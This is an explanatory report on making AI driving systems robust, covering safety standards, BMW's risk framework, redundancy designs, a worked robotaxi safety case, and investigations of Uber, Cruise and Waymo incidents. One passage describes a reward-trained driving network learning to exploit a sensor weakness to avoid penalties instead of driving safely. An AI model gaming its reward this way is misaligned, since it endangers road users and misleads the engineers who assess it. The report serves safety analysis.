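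ISO/PAS 8800 extends the two older standards to AI components and shifts attention from code to training data and development tools. Engineers can set a robustness target for a component, such as a maximum miss rate in fog. But Werling and colleagues point out that engineers must first derive that target from the acceptable risk for the car, a step that ISO 21448 leaves vague. They add that ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't vary its methods with the integrity level, so it lists the same methods for a component that could kill someone as for a less critical one.

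UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. It sets no pass mark for the vehicle's driving. The company has to address a long list of possible hazards and weaknesses, submit its argument to independent assessment, and monitor whether its assumptions hold after release. Robustness is therefore a claim the company must support. The argument has to cover the whole vehicle because safety is a property of systems, and Troubitsyna and colleagues consider a "safety metric" for a learned component a contradiction in terms.

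### Rules for driverless vehicles

The newest international rules also rely on safety cases. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Because countries belong to different treaties, the forum adopted two instruments, a regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and a global technical regulation. The first is not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives governments six months to object, and the regulation will not take effect if more than a fifth of the parties do so.

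Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor their vehicles after release. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of the forum's documents, the Japanese co-chair explains that the rules depend more on these processes and the safety case than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft has no single performance metric. A manufacturer therefore has to choose its own measure of robustness and defend it. An amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also requires manufacturers to describe how the vehicle responds to failures, including its fallback and the redundancy and diversity of its systems.

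This approach suits unforeseen inputs better than a fixed test, because a manufacturer can tune a car to pass any test whose contents it knows. However, safety then depends on assessors who can find gaps in the manufacturer's argument.

National rules differ in detail. The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. China's representative told the UN working group that China was preparing a more detailed regulation based on the global draft. The American representative said the United States would publish the draft for public comment.

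Regulators have not settled how to treat changes to a learned model. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating vehicle AI through a company's processes for data, development, testing and monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Authorities would then not have to reapprove the model after each update. Companies could fix a dangerous weakness faster, but an update that fixes one failure can also change how the car handles untested situations.

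### BMW's framework, step by step

Werling and colleagues describe the framework that BMW used to develop its first Level 3 system, the Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. They warn that their examples are simplified and the numbers in particular are not realistic, but the examples show how the method works.

The engineers begin by defining the product and the risk they will accept. The example system follows the vehicle ahead in its lane in traffic jams, and hands control back to the driver in rain, before roadworks and when the jam clears. If the driver doesn't respond, it stops in its lane. At each level of severity, its injury rate must be lower than that of human drivers by some safety factor. In the example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours.

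Next, the engineers list hazard scenarios, which are traffic situations in which the wrong behaviour could hurt someone. For a brief event, they estimate

rate of injury = rate of the scenario × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

where each probability assumes that the preceding events have happened. Setting the probability of wrong behaviour to 1 gives the risk if the car does nothing. The engineers can then accept the risk, change the product or require the car to respond.

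| Scenario | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead | 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours if the car doesn't react | Accept the risk |
| The car changes lanes when it shouldn't | The sensors could not plausibly meet the required failure rate | Leave out automatic lane changes |
| A stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane | One death in 500 hours if the car doesn't react | Require the car to avoid a collision |

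The blocked lane occurs once every 50 hours of driving, and one in ten collisions kills someone. If the engineers allow one death per billion hours from this scenario, the car must fail in no more than one of every two million encounters. Nobody could stage enough encounters on a test track to demonstrate that rate directly.

The engineers therefore design redundancy into the car. Camera, radar and lidar each feed a separate channel, which tracks obstacles and checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If two of the three channels request an emergency stop, the car brakes. Each channel uses a neural network trained on its own data to make joint failures less likely. A further "comfort channel" does the ordinary driving, and the emergency system intervenes only if the comfort channel's response is insufficient. The safety argument so relies on the perception in the three checking channels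 and the differences between them, not on the robustness of the comfort channel.

The fourth step is to measure how uncertain each component is. For a sensor channel, the engineers record the distance at which it detects the obstacle, not just whether it does, because a late detection may still turn a fatal crash into a minor one. They then look for conditions that affect this distance, such as rain, the car's speed and the angle of the stopped vehicle.

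Werling and colleagues use artificial data to show how easily engineers can miss an influence that appears only under certain conditions. In these data, the angle of the stopped vehicle matters only when the car is travelling fast. A team that changes one condition at a time, keeping the others at their low values, tests the angle only at low speed and finds no effect after 100 trials. A team that tests all 16 combinations of four conditions finds the effect after 96. This matters for robustness testing because a detector may work in either fog or low sun but fail when they occur together.

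The engineers then combine the measurements in a simulation. A computer draws values for variables such as the car's speed, the position of the stopped vehicle and the detection distances, allowing for how they depend on one another. For each draw, it calculates whether the car would crash, at what speed, and how likely an injury would be. In the example, 100,000 draws give 5.6 severe or fatal injuries per 100,000 encounters. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 injuries per million hours, about seven times the human rate.

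The engineers examine how the risk changes with each input. Speed matters most, because at higher speeds the sensors detect the obstacle later and the car needs longer to stop. Lowering the top speed would make the system much less useful. But the fleet data show that vehicles block the lane when the neighbouring lane is congested, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may travel than the traffic beside it. This brings the risk within budget without improving perception. It also gives the car more time to react to things in that lane that its sensors recognise poorly.

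Monitoring continues after release. A team examines every emergency stop and other minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet around the clock, and BMW can switch the system off on a stretch of road where incidents cluster. This step deals with surprises most directly, but only if they show up in the data, for example as an unexpected stop. A near miss that the car never detected might not appear there.

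Werling and colleagues claim that the framework supported the system's regulatory approval and brings the existing standards together. They also report that the fleet is performing within expected norms, but give no figures. Their evidence comes from slow motorway traffic, where there is normally a vehicle ahead to follow and there are few pedestrians, so it supports few conclusions about city streets.

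BMW acknowledges that no known method can guarantee a complete list of hazard scenarios, and that road conditions may change, possibly because of automated cars themselves. The calculated risk also excludes programming errors, since engineers have no widely accepted way to estimate their probability. For those errors, BMW relies on the development methods in ISO 26262.

### Where different designs put their robustness

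Other companies divide the work of driving differently. The table compares three basic designs by what has to go wrong before the car hits a pedestrian it could have avoided.

| Design | What has to go wrong | Where robustness matters most |
|---|---|---|
| One learned driver | The model makes a serious error | In the model itself |
| A learned driver with a rule-based check | The driver errs, and the check misses the danger or the backup fails | In the perception that supplies the check |
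| Two channels that can each drive alone | Both channels miss the pedestrian | In the differences between the channels |

Tesla and the British company Wayve are prominent builders of the single learned driver, a large network that takes in sensor data and produces the car's path or controls. Its builders argue that hand-written rules cannot cover the variety of real traffic, and that a fixed list of detected objects discards information the planner might need. A large fleet can also supply recordings of rare events for training. This design depends most heavily on premise 2, that training can make a model safer on inputs nobody foresaw.

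Salay and colleagues advised against end-to-end training in 2017. Engineers can check a conventional system part by part, but a network trained as a whole has no stable parts, and retraining it on slightly different data can rearrange its internal structure. A network trained by reward may also find a way to score well without driving safely. If it loses points for driving too close to other cars, for example, it might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer detects how close they are. Salay and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that end-to-end training needs exponentially more data in some cases. That result came from Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which sells a rival design.

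These objections mainly concern how well anyone can assess such a system. They don't show that it drives worse, and models have improved a great deal since 2017. A single model may even handle a strange scene better than a chain of modules, because it can use details the modules would have dropped. But when it makes a mistake, nothing else in the basic design stops the car from acting on it.

A rule-based check applies runtime assurance to the learned driver. In BMW's car, for example, simple distance rules can override the comfort channel. Werling and colleagues note that its design resembles one called Doer/Checker/Fallback, in which one part drives, another checks and a third takes over. Troubitsyna and colleagues doubt that engineers will be able to model neural networks formally, but report successful verification of planning and decision-making components. The rules can therefore be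 much more trustworthy than the driver they check.

But the rules depend on information about where the obstacles are, and in BMW's example neural networks supply that too. A verified rule to brake for any obstacle within 30 metres is useless if the perception system misses the obstacle. Companies that choose this design should therefore put at least as much effort into making the checker's perception robust as the driver's.

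Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, proposes a design with separate channels, which it calls True Redundancy. One subsystem uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each is meant to be able to drive the car by itself. Mobileye contrasts this with the usual practice of merging all the sensor data into a single picture. It claims that the car can keep driving if one subsystem fails, and that validation takes about 32,000 hours of data (the square root of a billion) instead of a billion.

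The square root of a billion is about 31,600. If each subsystem fails once in 31,600 hours and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in a given hour is

1/31,600 × 1/31,600 ≈ 1/1,000,000,000

Under the 3/n rule, each subsystem would need about 95,000 hours without a failure to show such a rate with 95% confidence. A merged system would need three billion hours, about 30,000 times as many.

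As with BMW's three sensors, the saving depends on the two subsystems failing independently. If an error in a map they share made both fail at once every 10 million hours, the car would fail about 100 times as often as calculated, and a 95,000-hour test would have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem.

How a company groups its sensors also matters. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background. If both miss the object, two of the three channels in BMW's vote are wrong, so the car doesn't brake. In Mobileye's design, only one subsystem is wrong, and the cameras may still detect the object. But two subsystems can disagree with no way to tell which is right. Braking whenever either one detects an obstacle is cautious, but then every false alarm stops the car. If they disagree about where the lane goes, neither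 answer is automatically the cautious one. Mobileye's later Primary/Guardian/Fallback design adds a third part, the guardian, which decides whether to use the primary system or switch to the fallback.

### A safety case for pedestrians in the rain

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis in a city at up to 50 km/h, including in moderate rain. One part of its safety case might claim that when a pedestrian is in the car's path in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, the car stops in time in all but one of 100,000 encounters.

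Rain affects both detection and braking. With a reaction time of half a second, the car needs about 21 metres to stop on a dry road if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 26 metres. The company therefore requires detection at 30 metres. It then has to break the claim into parts it can check.

The driverless train case by Schnitzer and colleagues offers a method for this. They treat "lack of robustness" as a concern whose absence the developer must show, and divide it into three goals. The developer must argue that deliberate attacks are not relevant, show that the model performs well enough under every listed condition, and search for weaknesses outside the list. For a listed condition i, such as rain, the test is

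PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ

where Dᵢ is a set of test images with that condition, PI is a measure of performance and vᵢ is a threshold set beforehand. The threshold should reflect how likely and how dangerous the condition is. For the robotaxi, a suitable measure is the share of pedestrians detected by 30 metres, since an average over every pixel would hide the one person who matters.

The table applies this to the robotaxi and adds the other parts that the claim needs.

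| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The camera model detects all but 1 in 1,000 pedestrians by 30 metres | 3,000 varied encounters in rain without a late detection | The test may contain too few children, wheelchairs or night scenes |
| A separate lidar and radar channel misses at most 1 in 100 of those the model misses | 300 failures of the camera model, all caught by the other channel | Such failures are rare, and staged ones may differ from real ones |
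| Simulated rain is a fair substitute for real rain | Similar performance, and similar activity inside the model, on both | The match may not hold for spray from a lorry |
| The car stops within 30 metres on wet roads | Braking tests with worn tyres and different surfaces | Oil or leaves may make the road more slippery |
| The car notices when rain exceeds the limit | Tests of a rain sensor against measured rainfall | A local downpour may begin faster than the car can respond |
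| A search outside the list has found no serious weakness | Tests with umbrellas, ponchos and reflections in puddles | The search covers only what its designers thought of |

The company gets its headline figure by multiplying the rates in the two perception sub-claims (1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000). The second sub-claim needs far more evidence than the first because the model fails only once in 1,000 encounters, so collecting 300 natural failures would take about 300,000 encounters. If the other channel misses half of the pedestrians that the model misses, the car fails once in 2,000 encounters, 50 times as often as the company claims. An assessor with limited time should examine the second sub-claim first.

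Schnitzer and colleagues give two reasons for leaving attacks out of the train's case. The project's risk analysis found it extremely unlikely that someone would create misleading images to hijack the system's behaviour. They also say that researchers still question whether it helps to test models against such attacks and train them to resist. Schnitzer and colleagues require a team with expertise in safety, AI and the application to approve the argument.

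That reasoning is less convincing for a robotaxi, which shares the street with thousands of people every day, some of whom may enjoy confusing it with a sticker or a printed figure. The company could follow Mohseni and colleagues, who class deliberate manipulation as a security concern, and deal with it in a separate security case. But somebody has to make sure the security team accepts the task. Even if attacks are handled separately, similar images can still confuse the car by accident, such as a pedestrian in an advertisement on the back of a van.

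Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a general goal into measurable ones can lose part of the original meaning, and that meeting all the measurable goals gives no estimate of the probability of harm. Every sub-claim about the robotaxi could be true, and the car could still hit someone who steps out from behind a bus 15 metres ahead. The claim about stopping in time needs a further sub-claim that the car slows down where people might be hidden.

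The company can also address the remaining doubt by changing how the car drives. If the car slows to 40 km/h in the wet, it needs only 18 metres to stop, so it can stop before reaching a pedestrian whom the model detects at 20 metres. BMW's example system avoids most of the problem by handing control to the driver when it rains. A robotaxi has no driver, so even a company that excludes rain from its operational design domain must show that the car can detect pedestrians in a sudden shower until it reaches a safe place to stop.

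## What the road record of driverless cars shows

Investigators, regulators and companies have described several failures of driverless cars in enough detail to show which layers of protection worked. The situations that caught the cars out were often more ordinary than the argument for robustness might suggest. In some cases the company already knew about the hazard, but the car had no good response to it.

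### A pedestrian who kept changing category

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what the system computed in the last seconds before the crash.

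| Seconds before impact | Category assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the neighbouring lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
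| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors worked throughout. But whenever the software changed how it classified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber's operators had encountered such pedestrians before, and their training covered them. The software kept reclassifying this one because her outline, with a bicycle at her side, fitted none of its categories for long. A more robust design would not have needed to classify her correctly. The software had tracked her for more than four seconds before it identified an emergency, and the repeated changes of category were themselves a sign that its classification was unreliable. At 45 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 39 metres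 to stop, and she was about 107 metres away when the radar first detected her.

Once the software detected the emergency, it did nothing for a second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. They expected the operator to step in, although the car gave her no warning when the delay began. After that second, the car still didn't brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only when hard braking would prevent the collision altogether. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the emergency would have cut this to about 18 mph, if the brakes had responded at once.

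The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system turned this off whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

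Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee rode in each car, mainly to take notes. Uber dropped this role so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

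The car nominally had three layers of protection, which were a driving system that could brake, a factory-fitted emergency brake and a human supervisor. Uber had disabled one of these layers and limited another, and was relying on the third in conditions that make people stop paying attention. To discover this, an assessor would have had to ask which layers were switched on, because calculating independent failure rates would not have revealed it.

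### A safe state that injured someone

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan struck a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A fraction of a second later it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

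The engineering firm Exponent concluded that no hardware or software fault contributed to the crash. Its analysis is part of the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The car was designed to stay put after a frontal collision with a pedestrian and to move out of traffic after a less serious one. Just before the impact, the laser scanners detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but a map error mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the car tried to move further over.

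Some protections worked even though the software had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian. The software still braked because something was occupying the road ahead. After a collision, it treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, so failing to classify her did not change its response. The dragging ended when a malfunction monitor detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others and stopped the car, without any information about a person underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

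Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving. Koopman suspects that earlier complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to have its cars clear the road quickly. That is reasonable after a breakdown, but *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation after the collision could have prevented the dragging entirely. A short wait for a person to look at the video would delay other drivers by a few seconds or minutes.

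It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But Koopman cites Exponent's own calculation that braking as soon as she entered the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead, would have prevented contact. At 18.4 mph, braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 4.8 metres. That leaves 1.7 metres, or about a fifth of a second, in which to react, so only a very fast machine could have stopped in time. A few seconds earlier, the car had also more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. A car that held back until she had reached the pavement would have had much more room to stop.

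Cruise employees called tracking a pedestrian through such a sequence an "insane hypothetical". They were right that nobody would have listed this exact sequence as a scenario. But a rule that the car must not move after hitting something until it is clear where any person is would have covered it, along with many other collisions that nobody has described. A cautious rule is therefore sometimes enough to make a system safer on inputs its designers did not foresee, as Premise 2 says they can, without better training.

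### Seven thousand dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

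A dark traffic light is an ordinary event, and the driving software mostly handled it. The system was overwhelmed because so many lights were dark at once. A small team can normally serve a large fleet because cars need help at largely unrelated times, but the power cut made them all need help at the same time.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and during a power cut each moving car asks for help once every 20 minutes on average. That makes 50 requests a minute. If the staff can answer only 40 a minute, the queue will grow until about 200 cars are waiting, each for about five minutes. It stops growing there because the 800 cars still moving send only 40 requests a minute. In a test on a normal day, with two requests a minute, the same team would have seemed far larger than necessary.

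If better software halved the rate at which each car requests help, the fleet would send at most 25 requests a minute and the backlog would disappear. The two-layer calculation leaves out this benefit of robustness. A fallback shared by a whole fleet has limited capacity, and a model that handles more situations by itself leaves more of that capacity for the cars that need it.

The backlog also left some robotaxis blocking others, according to an observer of the outage writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. No single car could detect this effect. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

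Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days. It planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also means fewer checks by people. Police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions during the power cut, and the cars would still have to recognise an officer's signal to stop.

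In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, damage roads and disrupt the mobile network at the same time, so the cars would need more remote help just as it became harder to get.

### Closed freeway lanes

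In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In such a recall, the company formally reports a safety defect to the federal regulator and usually fixes it with new software, so the cars don't have to return to a workshop.

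*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways from 11 November, saying they had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective measures and restrictions. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incidents and that there was no collision.

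Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. Safety problems had now halted its freeway rides in California twice in 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Later in November, Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says one was for cars entering closed freeway lanes and the other for cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and reports that the company had no final remedy.

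Roadworks are an obvious feature of freeways, and after June Waymo knew that its cars handled closures badly. These incidents are therefore weak evidence about unforeseen inputs, though each closure may have had an unfamiliar arrangement of signs and cones. They are better evidence about whether repairs work. The calculations of how quickly testing removes surprises assumed that every repair works, but here the same kind of failure recurred after Waymo, which has a great deal of data and money, had given the problem months of attention.

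In the cases that led to the ban, the protections inside the cars did not keep them out of the closures. A restriction on where the cars may drive, imposed by a regulator and then extended by the company, stopped further entries. Removing freeways from the operational design domain is crude, but it works whatever the reason for the error. The restriction depended on someone noticing the earlier failures, and on those failures being harmless enough to serve as warnings, which a road crew behind the cones could not have counted on.

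### What an 82% reduction measures

Despite these incidents, the average record is very good. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026).

Most of the difficulty is in making the crash rates of robotaxis and human drivers comparable. In a 2025 paper on the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues divided the number of crashes, whoever was at fault, by the distance driven. They compared the result with police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same cities, using only surface streets and giving more weight to the districts where the robotaxis drive most. They also raised the human figure to allow for crashes that nobody reports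 to the police, since Waymo has to report its own. The US road safety regulator estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

This last adjustment doesn't change the conclusion much, though it looks like one a company could use to make its record seem better. If the adjusted figure for human drivers is 100 crashes and Waymo has 18, Waymo's reduction is 82%. Without the adjustment, the human figure would be 68 and the reduction would be 74%.

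The reinsurance company Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police reports, and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Insurers and police record different things, so this supports the earlier comparison, though Waymo helped write this study too. The human average in such comparisons includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. That average is the right standard for asking whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, but a passenger who would otherwise travel with a careful, sober driver gains less.

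Chance can't explain a difference this large. At the national injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be expected to cause about 208 injuries in 270 million miles. An 82% reduction would leave about 37.

Waymo has not driven far enough to give a reasonably precise estimate of its death rate. At the national rate, human drivers would have only about three deaths over the same distance, and Waymo has covered about 3% of the miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires for such an estimate. Waymo has also changed its software many times, and Koopman's warning that updates can invalidate earlier experience applies to good records as well as bad ones.

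Cruise's experience shows why short safety records call for caution. Before its car dragged the pedestrian, the company had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. By the 3/n rule, that record shows with 95% confidence only that pedestrian injuries happen less than once in about 1.7 million miles. It couldn't show what the car would do with a person underneath it, because that had never happened.

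Robotaxis can also have a good average safety record and still handle rare events poorly. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 99 in familiar situations and one in a strange situation. Robotaxis that avoid 90% of the familiar crashes would have about 10 of them over the same distance. They could then have eight crashes in strange situations, eight times as many as people do, and still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall.

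In this example the robotaxi is clearly the better choice for the public, even though it is much worse at handling surprises. A developer with a limited budget may prevent more injuries by reducing common crashes at junctions than by preparing for unexpected situations. But nearly half of the robotaxi's remaining crashes come from situations that caused 1% of the human ones, so robustness matters more as ordinary driving improves.

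Injury statistics also leave out failures that hurt nobody. The incidents on Highway 101 added nothing to the count of injury crashes, and neither does a car that waits at a dark signal, unless someone runs into it and is hurt. If the car delayed an ambulance and a patient was harmed as a result, that harm would not be counted as a crash. Investigations explain such failures much better, but they can't show how common the failures are, since investigators study a case because something went wrong. A regulator needs both injury statistics and investigations, along with a count of near misses and blocked roads per million miles.

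### One driver in thousands of cars

Human drivers make mistakes individually, but robotaxis from one company share a software version, so a weakness in one car is present in all of them. When three of these cars enter the same road closure, that is closer to one failure than to three independent ones.

Suppose that 1,000 human drivers each have a 1% chance of misreading a new kind of road sign on a given day. On average, 10 will misread it, and more than 20 will do so on fewer than one day in 500. Now suppose that a fleet of 1,000 identical cars has a 1% chance each day of receiving an update that makes every car misread the sign. The average is again 10, but the number on any day is either none or 1,000. The same average can therefore result from a few small accidents each day, for which a city has enough ambulances, or from a rare day on which the whole fleet fails.

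Real fleets are less uniform than this, because identical cars meet different traffic and see the same sign from different angles. A company can also limit the danger by updating a few cars first and waiting before it updates the rest. This protects well against errors in the update that appear quickly, but it would not have revealed the problem with the power cut, which arose only when much of the fleet needed help at once. To find that kind of weakness, a company has to simulate the whole fleet and its remote staff during a power cut to a third of the city.

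Shared software has an equally large advantage. A robotaxi company that knows how to fix an error can correct it in thousands of cars overnight, whereas what a human driver learns from a near miss never reaches other drivers.

### Robustness or repair

A recall comes after a failure, so it is not robustness and can't protect the first person affected. How well it protects people after that depends on how soon the company notices the problem, how long it takes to find a remedy, and what the cars do in the meantime.

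Suppose a fleet drives five million miles a week and encounters a certain hazard once in a million miles. If the company takes three weeks to fix the problem and leaves its cars on the road, they will meet the hazard 15 more times. If it takes them off the affected roads within a day, they will meet it about once. Doubling the fleet halves the time to the first warning but doubles the number of encounters during the repair. A growing company must therefore either repair faults faster or be more willing to suspend part of its service. Cruise kept its fleet running after the crash, which its chief executive defended by calling the event an extremely rare "edge case". California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, and the company then paused its driverless cars everywhere and recalled 950 driving systems.

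Some updates do make a system more robust. After the death in Tempe, Uber closed a particular gap in its software by allowing for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It also made the software keep an object's past positions when the object's category changed. This helps with anything the software has trouble classifying, such as a person in a wheelchair towing a trolley, even if no engineer anticipated it. Other changes would help against many causes of a crash. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable collision, changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and put a second person back in the car.

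The companies' evidence for their repairs is narrower. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software and found that the car would have started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. Cruise told the regulator that its update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. These results are necessary, since a repair that fails on the original case is useless, but each covers only the event that the company's engineers had studied most closely.

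Waymo's freeway remedy needs a harder test. Its engineers could develop the update using some of the 11 known entries into closed lanes and keep the others for the final test. They could then add closures marked in ways the cars have not encountered, such as by a line of parked lorries or a single worker waving a torch at night. If the cars also stay out of those, the update has given them some ability to handle closed roads unlike any they have encountered before.

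## Uses in aviation, medicine, finance and decisions about people

A driverless car can often protect people by slowing down and stopping. Other systems' options depend on which unexpected conditions they face, which states are safe, how much time they have and who can take over. The table lists these factors for one example from each of five fields.

| Example | A possible surprise | Safe state | Time to act | Fallback |
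|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter jet in a dive | Anything that stops the pilot from pulling up | Flying level or climbing | Seconds | An automatic recovery system |
| Program that reads chest X-rays | A hospital with different equipment and patients | No diagnosis until a doctor has read the scan | Minutes to days | A radiologist |
| Automated share trading | Other programs that react in a new way | A pause in trading | Seconds | The exchange, then human traders |
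| Decision on a benefit claim | A claimant who fits none of the usual categories | None that is harmless to everyone | Days to weeks | A caseworker |
| AI agent that works on the web | An obstacle its instructions don't mention | Stopping with nothing half done | Usually hours | The user |

### Learned components in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for learned components. In November 2025 it proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation. Draft guidance that EASA released in June 2026 covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). This goes beyond the 2021 analysis by Delseny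 and colleagues, which covered only models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI. At level 0 the system processes information without a link to a decision, and at level 1 it assists a person. At level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it may act with little or no human intervention in real time. A system that moves from level 2 to level 3 therefore loses most of the protection that human oversight provides, and the remaining layers have to make up for it.

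EASA applies similar reasoning to software tools. A tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without such a check. This is sensible, but the check has to cover what the tool leaves out. Suppose a model selects engine parts for inspection and a mechanic examines every part it selects. The mechanic will catch false alarms but miss any cracks in the parts the model didn't select.

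The agency also wants applicants to show that their tests cover abnormal conditions and edge cases, and that people can realistically perform their expected role in an emergency. It warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

### An override that saves pilots

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a tight turn or become so disoriented that they fly into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The system is a working example of runtime assurance, though it overrides a human pilot rather than an automated controller.

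The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to NASA, which helped develop it, the system first warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

The height the aircraft needs depends on its speed v, the angle γ of its dive and the acceleration a with which it can bend its path upwards. Ignoring the time it takes to roll,

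height lost ≈ (v² / a) × (1 − cos γ)

An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second with a centripetal acceleration of about 40 metres per second squared loses about 460 metres of height in pulling out of a 45-degree dive and 780 metres from a 60-degree dive. A fixed minimum height would therefore be too low for some dives and needlessly high for others.

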